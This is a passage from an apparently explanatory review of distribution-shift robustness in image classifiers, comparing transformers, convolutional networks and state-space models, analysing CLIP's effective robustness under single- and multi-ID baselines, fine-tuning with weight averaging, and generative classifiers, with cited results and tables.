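The older convolutional network beats ViT-B/16 on all three shifts at equal ID accuracy, even on ImageNet-A. Swin-L lies between the two ConvNeXts in ID accuracy. Linear interpolation between them gives about 54.8% on ImageNet-A for a ConvNeXt as accurate as Swin-L, so Swin-L leads by almost 5 points. Its lead is less than a point on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, so among these modern models the transformer has a substantial advantage only on ImageNet-A, which was filtered using a ResNet.

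Pinto and colleagues also tested whether self-attention protects a model from shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that either half was enough to determine the label, and fine-tuned each model on the combined pictures. Accuracy stayed near 100% for almost every model when they randomised the photographs, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they randomised the digits. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned to use the digit, which was easier, and mostly ignored the photograph.

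Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, found a transformer more robust than a closely matched convolutional network. They trained ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe and made two changes to its design, which brought its ImageNet accuracy to 80.2%, against 79.9% for a small transformer of similar size. On corrupted images, the transformer was right 58.0% of the time and the ResNet 52.1%, a large difference.

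Their claim that DeiT-S is more robust than ConvNeXt-T is harder to judge. They base it on the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps on corrupted pictures, which is 72.7% for DeiT-S and 72.0% for ConvNeXt-T. ConvNeXt-T has higher absolute accuracy on both clean pictures (82.1% against 79.9%) and corrupted ones (59.1% against 58.1%). A 0.7-point lead in this ratio would normally be weak evidence, but the ratio tends to rise with ID accuracy, so the comparison is biased against DeiT-S. If ConvNeXt-T had lost only as much as DeiT-S on the probit scale, it would have scored about 61% on corrupted pictures.

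The transformer also did better in a pair with closer ID accuracies. DeiT-B (81.8%) classified 62.7% of corrupted images correctly, 3.6 points more than ConvNeXt-T. DeiT-B has about three times as many parameters, but in Miller and colleagues' experiments, changing only a model's size moved it along the line relating ID to out-of-distribution accuracy, not off it. Swin-T, another transformer, scored only 55.4% on corrupted images despite an ID accuracy of 81.3%, so the advantage belongs to DeiT and not to transformers in general. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Swin-T's small attention windows explain its lower score.

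### A benchmark with the opposite result

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 known architectures with aligned settings. They found that, at comparable model sizes, convolutional networks were more robust than transformers to corruptions and other "natural noises", and to small differences in how software decodes and resizes images. Transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks. These findings are nearly the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found.

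Aligning the settings did not equalize in-distribution accuracy. The four most accurate models on clean ImageNet pictures were all convolutional, and one of them, ResNeXt-101, ranked first on both clean and corrupted pictures. The ranking on corrupted pictures could therefore reflect accuracy on clean ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Swin-B, however, ranked fifth on clean pictures but first on ImageNet-A. The adversarial result is less contradictory than it seems, because Bai and colleagues also found a small advantage for the transformer before they trained both networks to resist attacks.

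### Why careful studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fair training recipe. The same recipe may suit one family better, as the failed adversarial training runs showed, but if each family keeps its own, a difference in robustness may come from the recipe. Bai and colleagues handled this best by trying many recipes on ResNet-50 and reporting how far each one closed the gap.

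Studies also choose different models to represent a family, and models within a family vary widely. *CNS-Bench* reports relative corruption errors of 0.926 for ViT-B/16 and 0.610 for DeiT3-B/16, a transformer of the same size with a newer training recipe. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, scored 0.686, making it more robust than ViT-B/16 but less robust than DeiT3-B/16. Which family appears more robust therefore depends on which transformer a study uses.

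The robustness gap between a transformer and a convolutional network can depend on whether the two are matched by parameters, computation or in-distribution accuracy. In the 300-epoch experiments, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters, by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it leads ResNet-101, which has similar accuracy, by only 1.6 points. Pinto and colleagues argue that parameter counts are a poor guide to what a network can do, citing two transformers with about 305 million parameters each, one of which needs four times as much computation as the other.

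Even image preprocessing affects the results. When Pinto and colleagues changed it, the smallest BiT network's score rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, but fell slightly on ImageNet-R. These gains are larger than most differences between architectures in this literature.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the test sets. The better-matched comparisons agree fairly well when each type of distribution shift is considered separately. DeiT beats ordinary ResNets on corrupted and stylised images, while the two families perform similarly on ImageNetV2, renditions and sketches. Transformers do better on ImageNet-A in most pairs, partly because that dataset was filtered to keep images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

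### State-space models

Recent comparisons add a third architecture. A state-space model processes the patches of a picture one after another and keeps a running summary of them, its state. In the simplest form,

h_t = A · h_{t−1} + B · x_t  and  y_t = C · h_t

Here x_t is the current patch, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A controls how quickly older patches fade from the state, B controls what enters it, and C controls what the model reads out. In Mamba, a widely used version, B and C change with the input, so the model can keep some patches and discard others. The computation grows linearly with the number of patches, whereas self-attention grows quadratically because it compares every pair. VMamba, a version for images, scans the image along four paths so that each patch receives information from every direction.

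VMamba's lead in *CNS-Bench* depends on the measure. It had the lowest relative corruption error among the architectures, at 0.574, though a larger DeiT3 transformer matched that score. ConvNeXt-B had a slightly lower total error (0.359 against 0.371, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1). ConvNeXt-B was more accurate before the shift and lost more of its accuracy under it, which is some evidence that VMamba has higher effective robustness. But the models' in-distribution accuracies were similar rather than equal, and the researchers did not correct for the differences when they ranked the architectures.

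*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) orders the architectures differently. On several shifted variants of ImageNet, a standard vision transformer was most accurate, followed by Mamba and then by a transformer with a form of attention that needs less compute. The paper explains this order by the mathematical rank of the operations, a measure of how varied their outputs can be. However, it compares raw accuracy on these variants, so a model could come first simply because it was better at ImageNet.

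Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, trained models that match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and used VMamba as the image encoder. They trained every model on the same 12 million captioned pictures. Their Mamba-2 version averaged 34.8% on five shifted test sets, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer. It also led on ImageNet itself, 43.5% to 40.7%, so its lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1.6 under the shifts.

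Almost all of the Mamba-2 model's lead in the average comes from one test set, ImageNet-O, where it was 9.7 points ahead. It also led by 2.6 points on ImageNetV2 but was slightly behind on the other three sets. The text encoders differed as well. On 28 ordinary classification tasks, the Mamba-2 model trailed the best transformer on average (26.9% against 27.3%), and accuracy fell to 26.1% when Shabtay and colleagues gave VMamba the same text encoder as the transformers. The experiment therefore does not show that the image architecture made the model more robust.

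In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Shabtay and colleagues trained tiny versions of both architectures on CIFAR-10, with the image patches either in their normal places or shuffled. VMamba was slightly better on normal images (69.3% against 67.5%) but much worse on shuffled ones (46.4% against 59.7%). It relies more on the arrangement of the patches, which could help under some shifts and hurt under others.

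Two further papers leave the question open because they do not compare families at equal accuracy. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds CLIP's transformers more robust than its ResNets in six fields, including medical and satellite images, but the transformers were also substantially more accurate on clean images. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's weights to predict how much accuracy it will lose under a shift, but only relative to other models with the same architecture and training objective.

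### Does attention itself carry the robustness?

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) changed the attention inside small vision transformers to test whether self-attention deserves the credit it is given. The experiments used 100 of ImageNet's classes. Some networks started from all the weights of a pre-trained "teacher". Others started from random weights and learned to copy only the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on every other patch.

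The networks trained to copy the teacher's attention did so almost perfectly, ending on average 97 times closer to it than the networks that started from the teacher's weights. Yet at the planned end of training, the copying networks kept a smaller share of their accuracy on shifted images. When Ponnock let the training schedules run to completion, this difference nearly vanished in two of three repetitions, although the attention maps had barely changed.

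Ponnock then added a penalty that forced different patches to attend to different places. Attention changed by half the distance between the two kinds of network, but robustness did not change detectably. Saving each network every five epochs let Ponnock compare versions with the same ID accuracy. These experiments cover only one small architecture and no convolutional networks. Within that range, they suggest that a transformer's robustness depends much more on the features it learns than on where its attention falls.

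## CLIP and the choice of in-distribution test

Most comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks use ImageNet both to train the models and to measure their ID accuracy. CLIP is trained on captioned images from the web instead, so its ImageNet score is not strictly an ID accuracy. The baseline curve β(x) takes that score as its input, so a different choice of ID test can change which models look robust.

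### Classifying pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder g that turns a picture x into a list of numbers and a text encoder h that turns a caption s into a list of the same length. The similarity of picture and caption is ⟨g(x), h(s)⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training uses a contrastive objective, which means that it adjusts both encoders on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

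To use CLIP zero-shot on ImageNet, a developer writes a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" for each class. The predicted class is the one whose caption s_j is most similar to the picture:

prediction = argmax_j ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩

The encoded captions play the part of an ordinary classifier's final layer, but they come from class names and not from labelled examples.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet models on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used. Every CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller.

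A baseline line from Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, gives an idea of the size of the effect. For ImageNetV2 it is

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896

The largest CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. The line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 at that accuracy, but CLIP scored 70.1%, so its ρ is about +5.9 points. Taori and colleagues had found a best value of around 2 points on this test set. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.2%, slightly more than on ImageNet, though ImageNet-A covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

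Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns found only in ImageNet, because it was not trained on ImageNet. They added that CLIP's robustness might instead come from its large, varied training data or from the captions.

### Captions, objective or data?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate these causes. They first added language to ImageNet by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures, and trained a CLIP model on the pictures and text. They also trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. On most natural shifts both kinds of model followed the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

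Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much, and the CLIP model trained on them reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions, which raised accuracy but not ρ.

Fang and colleagues then did the reverse and removed language from the training data of a robust CLIP model. That dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and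 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

In one further experiment, changing the wording of the prompts sometimes raised ρ, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have. In another, models trained with a contrastive objective on ImageNet's images had little or no ρ.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness is almost entirely due to the source of its training data. Their two experiments are convincing about language, since adding it to ImageNet did not create robustness and removing most of it from YFCC did not destroy it. A result from Andreassen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took a Big Transfer network, trained on Google's JFT pictures with class labels and no captions, and used it as a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes. It had about as much ρ on ImageNetV2 as CLIP, at an ImageNet accuracy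 about 5 points lower.

The case against dataset size is weaker. Fang and colleagues ruled it out by citing earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset left ρ unchanged, but those models were trained and tested on data from the same source. When Andreassen and colleagues pre-trained networks on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, larger fractions gave a higher peak in ρ, up to a point. Size may therefore matter when the pre-training data come from a different source than the ID test.

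Fang and colleagues also call the web data more diverse. Their experiments show that the data source matters, but YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of diversity or any other single property.

### Two tests, two rankings

Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 75% on ImageNet and 60% on held-out web pictures, while a model trained on web pictures scores 65% on ImageNet and 70% on the web pictures. Both score 60% on a shifted test set. If ImageNet is the ID test, the web model looks more robust because it matches the other model under the shift despite its lower ID accuracy. The ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason if the web pictures are the ID test.

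In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. They also built a second in-distribution test from YFCC by matching picture tags to ImageNet's class names and holding out 50 pictures per class. The YFCC models' line was higher over most of the range when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, but the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher when accuracy on the YFCC test was used instead.

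A model usually does worse on an ID test that does not match its training data. Single-ID evaluation controls for accuracy on only one ID test. If that test is a mismatch for the model, the evaluation predicts a low OOD accuracy, and an ordinary OOD result looks like robustness.

### A baseline with two inputs

Shi and colleagues' remedy is multi-ID evaluation. It uses one ID test for each training source and predicts OOD accuracy from both scores:

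β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

Here x and y are the accuracies on the two ID tests. On the logit scale, the baseline is a plane instead of a line. With w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.35, it predicts 59.9% for the imaginary ImageNet model above and 59.5% for the web model. Both models scored 60%, which is within 0.5 percentage points of the baseline.

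To fit the plane well, Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained networks on between 5% and 50% of each dataset, and on mixtures of ImageNet with either YFCC or a 15-million-picture sample of LAION, another collection of captioned web pictures. They fitted both the plane and the single-ID baselines to all these models, which is why ImageNet models have negative values in the single-ID comparison.

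| Models compared | Average ρ, ImageNet test only | Average ρ, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (against LAION) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet (against YFCC) | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |

The average lead of LAION models over ImageNet models fell from 11 points to nothing. The quality of the fits is better evidence than these averages, because any group that helps to determine a baseline tends to end up near it:

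| Shifted test set | R² with LAION, one test | R² with LAION, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 |

With 107 models, the increase in R² from 0.216 to 0.982 cannot come only from adding an input to the least-squares fit, although an extra input never lowers R² on the data used to fit it. On renditions and sketches, the ImageNet and LAION models lie on such different lines that a single line fits neither group, and accuracy on the LAION test accounts for nearly all of that difference.

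Using two ID tests instead of one also changes an earlier result. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models used zero-shot on CIFAR-10's classes lie above the usual CIFAR-10 line. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ImageNet had an average ρ of +2.58 on three CIFAR-like test sets with one ID test, and +0.04 with two.

### What remained

Shi and colleagues also scored models that had played no part in the fit. The most telling were CLIP models trained by the OpenCLIP project on some 400 million LAION pictures:

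| Shifted test set | ρ, ImageNet test only | ρ, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | +6.94 | −1.35 |

Most of the apparent advantage disappeared here too, and because these models were not used in the fit, this supports the method more strongly than results from the fitted models can. The two-test average is only 1.30, but it combines a sizeable lead on renditions with small deficits elsewhere. The 7.49 points could be a real benefit of much more data or an error of extrapolation, since Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to CLIP models with ResNet encoders and at most 15 million LAION pictures, while these models were transformers trained on far more data.

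SLIP, which combines CLIP with SimCLR, kept an average of 3.19 points when trained on YFCC, and about 5 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because SimCLR trains on altered images and may in effect change the training distribution.

### Is the second test a fair control?

The argument for the second test is that ID accuracy should mean the same thing for every model. An ImageNet model is tested on data from its training distribution, so a LAION model should be too.

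LAION contains many drawings and paintings, which complicates its use as an in-distribution test. Suppose a web test is 86% photographs and 14% drawings. Two models each get 70% of the photographs right, but one gets 60% of the drawings right and the other 20%. Their scores on the web test are 68.6% and 63.0%, and the whole difference comes from drawings. An analyst who holds the web score fixed and then compares the models on ImageNet-Sketch has removed part of the difference in skill that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to measure.

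Shi and colleagues assume that the two ID tests are closer to each other than to the shifted data. For sketches, that is reasonable only if few web pictures look like sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions make up about 14% of a deduplicated version of LAION and about 1% of ImageNet's training set. The fits for renditions and sketches were also the two that improved most with the second test.

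ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so drawings cannot explain the result there. The lead of LAION models over ImageNet models on this dataset fell from 2.6 points to about zero. For this distribution shift, Shi and colleagues' explanation is convincing: much of the lead came from comparing both groups using a test that was in-distribution for only one of them.

Whether to use the second test depends on the purpose of the comparison. Multi-ID evaluation controls for the training data fairly well, so it suits a study of whether CLIP's training objective makes models robust. It does not suit a study of whether web data make models robust, because better accuracy on web pictures is one way the data help. Shi and colleagues write that zero-shot CLIP has no gain in effective robustness, while Fang and colleagues write that the data cause the gain. These conclusions conflict less than they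 seem to, because Shi and colleagues control for the data and Fang and colleagues treat them as the cause. A developer who only needs to classify sketches should still prefer the web-trained model, regardless of its ρ.

Multi-ID evaluation also requires a test set from every model's training source. The CLIP models that started the debate were trained on 400 million captioned images that OpenAI keeps private, so nobody outside the company can build such a test set for them. Fitting the baseline would also require more models for each additional training source.

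### Removing similar pictures from the training data

Researchers can also change the training data directly, which avoids the choice of baseline. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether CLIP does well on sketches because it has seen nearly the same sketches in training. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's pictures have a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a near-duplicate and 35% of sketches without any similar training picture.

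The researchers measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the outputs of a CLIP image encoder. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures and left a training set that was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

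A CLIP model trained without the closest matches scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.21%. Its ImageNet accuracy was 68.34%, and the baseline for ImageNet models predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at that level. The deletion therefore removed only about 5 of some 36 points of effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, a similar deletion reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.48%.

However, the deletion removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test's sketches of dogs, and left many other drawings in place. In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the reduced training set still contained at least 11 million renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train programs that sorted the rest. They set these programs to be right about 98% of the time when assigning a picture to a category, which meant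 discarding many usable pictures. This produced one set of 57 million natural pictures and another of 16 million renditions.

They then trained the same CLIP model on equally large sets with different contents:

| 57 million training pictures | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

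Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural pictures hardly changed. The contrast was larger after the researchers removed misfiled pictures from the test sets (17.8% against 39.6% on renditions). The random selection also contained many ambiguous pictures that the natural set lacked, so clear renditions are not the only difference between the first and last rows. Comparing the first row with the middle one is cleaner and gives nearly the same result.

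This largely overturns the 2023 conclusion for drawings and paintings. CLIP needed to see pictures in the same style as the test pictures, though not near-copies of them. The experiment also supports the worry about the second ID test, because CLIP's skill with renditions comes mostly from web data that such a test would sample.

The model trained only on natural pictures had as high a ρ as other LAION models, averaged over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Training on drawings therefore cannot account for CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured ρ with ImageNet as the only in-distribution test, so this result is open to Shi and colleagues' objection.

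### Backgrounds and words that mislead CLIP

Researchers built many shifted test sets around the mistakes of ImageNet models, but CLIP may make different mistakes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, created CounterAnimal to look for them. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided between typical and unusual backgrounds. CLIP models lost substantial accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. According to Wang and colleagues, CLIP models with different architectures and training data all learned these spurious background cues, which had little influence on ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

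The choice of pictures may have biased this comparison against CLIP, as the choice of pictures for ImageNet-A biases comparisons against ResNets. A blog post, *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), describes the easy group as animals in common backgrounds that CLIP models classify correctly. If the creators chose pictures partly because CLIP classified them correctly, CLIP's accuracy on that group is too high and its drop too large. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the drops. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but weaker evidence that ImageNet models are more robust overall.

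Other tests confirm that backgrounds affect CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds in the waterbirds dataset when they were in front of water, and 70.1% when the same birds were in front of land. But *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. CLIP did significantly worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with pictures that contained text. These weaknesses come from the way CLIP classifies, since it has to interpret words such as "crane" and an ImageNet classifier does not.

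Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on misleading text, ImageNet-A and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. SigLIP2, a newer family trained to match pictures and captions, did best overall. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A and on photographs with misleading labels attached. Jia and colleagues compared raw accuracies without a baseline curve, so SigLIP2's lead may partly reflect higher general accuracy. They say standard and attack-resistant CLIP have comparable ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet-A scores are very sensitive to small differences in ImageNet accuracy.

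### Robustness fades during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to recover some of the ImageNet accuracy that CLIP loses when used zero-shot. Radford and colleagues replaced the encoded captions with a final layer trained on ImageNet, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4% but slightly lowered average accuracy under distribution shift.

Andreassen and colleagues tracked this process after each pass through the data as they fine-tuned Big Transfer networks, pre-trained on JFT, on ImageNet. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined. By the end, none remained on ImageNetV2, though some did on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The decline during fine-tuning may explain why the Big Transfer networks in Taori and colleagues' collection lay slightly below the curve despite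 their extra data, since the published scores came from the end of training.

At the peak, the best of the networks correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet pictures that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Mania and Sra's account of the linear trend implies that robust models should differ from ordinary ones in this way. The fine-tuned Big Transfer network's predictions once again largely resembled those of ordinary models.

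The networks' ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising as ρ declined, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline. Stopping at the peak of ρ would preserve ρ but leave accuracy lower on both tests.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve ρ as accuracy rose. In one, they took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and kept training it on ImageNet images while fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. This left its ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39% but preserved no more ρ, so forgetting the earlier task is not enough to explain the loss. Reusing the original class labels did not help either. Fine-tuning on difficult examples raised ρ but lowered final accuracy, and changing the order of easy and difficult examples did not help.

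The choice of ID test also affects this result. Shi and colleagues' zero-shot LAION models had an average ρ of +5.96 with one ID test and 0.00 with two. Their LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged −1.29 with one ID test and +2.01 with two. With two ID tests, fine-tuning therefore did not reduce effective robustness on average.

### Averaging the weights

Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy outright, which no choice of baseline can explain away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all the layers of the largest CLIP model on ImageNet. Average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model θ₀ with the same weight of the fine-tuned model θ₁:

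θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. In the table, the values of ρ come from applying Andreassen and colleagues' line to Wortsman and colleagues' accuracies:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
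| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| All layers, weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

Averaging preserved about a third of the zero-shot model's ρ on ImageNetV2. The averaged model's relative robustness is more impressive, with average accuracy under shift 3.5 points higher than the zero-shot model's. Its ImageNet accuracy was also about 10 points higher.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network no better than chance. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights. When only the final layer changes, averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under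 most shifts, so the more accurate model tended to determine the averaged prediction.

Averaging also raised OOD performance on other data, beating ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on FMoW's satellite pictures and 6.2 on iWildCam's wildlife photographs. Across the six additional shifts that Wortsman and colleagues tested, it lowered accuracy on the reference data by at most 0.3 points.

Their experiments also included two fine-tuning runs of ten passes each, one with ten times the learning rate (the size of the training steps) of the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift. Researchers who fine-tune one model from each family and match them on ImageNet accuracy could therefore mistake a difference in learning rate for a difference between families.

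## Generative classifiers

Most of CLIP's robustness comes from its training data. Researchers have also tried to improve robustness without extra data by changing what a model learns to predict.

### Two ways to classify

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative. They learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label, which is also what a program needs in order to produce new examples of a class. It then applies Bayes' rule:

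p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′)

Here p(y) is the share of examples with label y, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose a picture is three times as probable under "water bird" as under "land bird", but only 20% of the birds are water birds. The products are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the classifier predicts "land bird".

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give a reason to expect generative classifiers to be robust. If most water birds in the training set appear in front of water, a discriminative model can label most of them correctly from the background. Its loss on those pictures then falls to almost zero, so further training does little to teach it what the birds look like, and it memorises the few exceptions. A generative model still has to learn what the birds look like, because its training objective covers the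 bird as well as the water.

### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. During training it sees noisy pictures with their labels and learns to predict the noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such models into classifiers without further training:

1. Add random noise ε to the picture x, giving x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t sets how much of the picture remains.
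2. For each label y, let the network predict the noise, ε_θ(x_t, y), and record the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖².
3. Repeat with other noise samples and noise levels, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method uses the average error in place of −log p(x|y), which is too hard to compute exactly. The usual bound on that quantity weights noise levels differently, but weighting them equally raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.6% to 77.5%. The error varies far more between noise samples than between labels, so the method uses the same samples for every label and compares the differences in error.

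Classifying one ImageNet picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion takes about 1,000 seconds, even when the program drops unlikely labels early.

Li, Kumar and Pathak classify text by putting a label token in front of a comment and having a language model predict the comment word by word. The log probabilities of the words sum to log p(x|y), so classifying a comment takes one pass through the model per label.

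### The five datasets

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained diffusion models on four image datasets and a language model on CivilComments. The discriminative models were ResNets for images and a transformer for text. They trained every model from scratch and selected models by in-distribution validation accuracy, averaged over classes. Besides standard training, they tried three methods for countering spurious features. Two concentrate on examples that are hard for a first model, and the third, rebalancing, samples every class equally often.

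Each cell gives ID accuracy followed by accuracy under the shift, both in percent. The second number is worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon17, where it is OOD accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best of the three other methods | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
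| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

CelebA consists of portraits, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so models tend to use gender as a shortcut.

The generative classifier has the best second number in every row, but the reasons differ. On Waterbirds and FMoW, Li, Kumar and Pathak plotted the models and found the generative ones on the same trend line as the discriminative ones. Their ρ is therefore about zero, and the gain comes from higher in-distribution accuracy. The gain is still large, with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rising by 47 points.

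On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers are more accurate under distribution shift than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. The Camelyon17 results are too noisy to tell whether the same is true there.

### Is it effective robustness?

Li, Kumar and Pathak call generative classifiers the "first algorithmic approach" to show effective robustness. That claim is too broad, because Taori and colleagues had already found a positive ρ and τ on ImageNet-R for an adversarially trained network. The narrower claim, that generative training produces effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, needs a closer look at the numbers.

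On CelebA, one discriminative method nearly matched the generative classifier's ID accuracy, at 90.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 34.0%, 35 points lower than the generative classifier's. A rebalanced ResNet, however, comes within half a point of the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy and has 2.9 points higher ID accuracy. These results are a good reason to choose the ResNet over the generative classifier, and it also takes much less compute to run.

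On CivilComments, the four discriminative methods in the comparison have ID accuracies between 87.9% and 90.6%, and the generative classifier has 79.8%. The size of the generative classifier's ρ therefore depends on how well a discriminative model would score under distribution shift if its ID accuracy were also 79.8%, about eight points below the lowest of the four.

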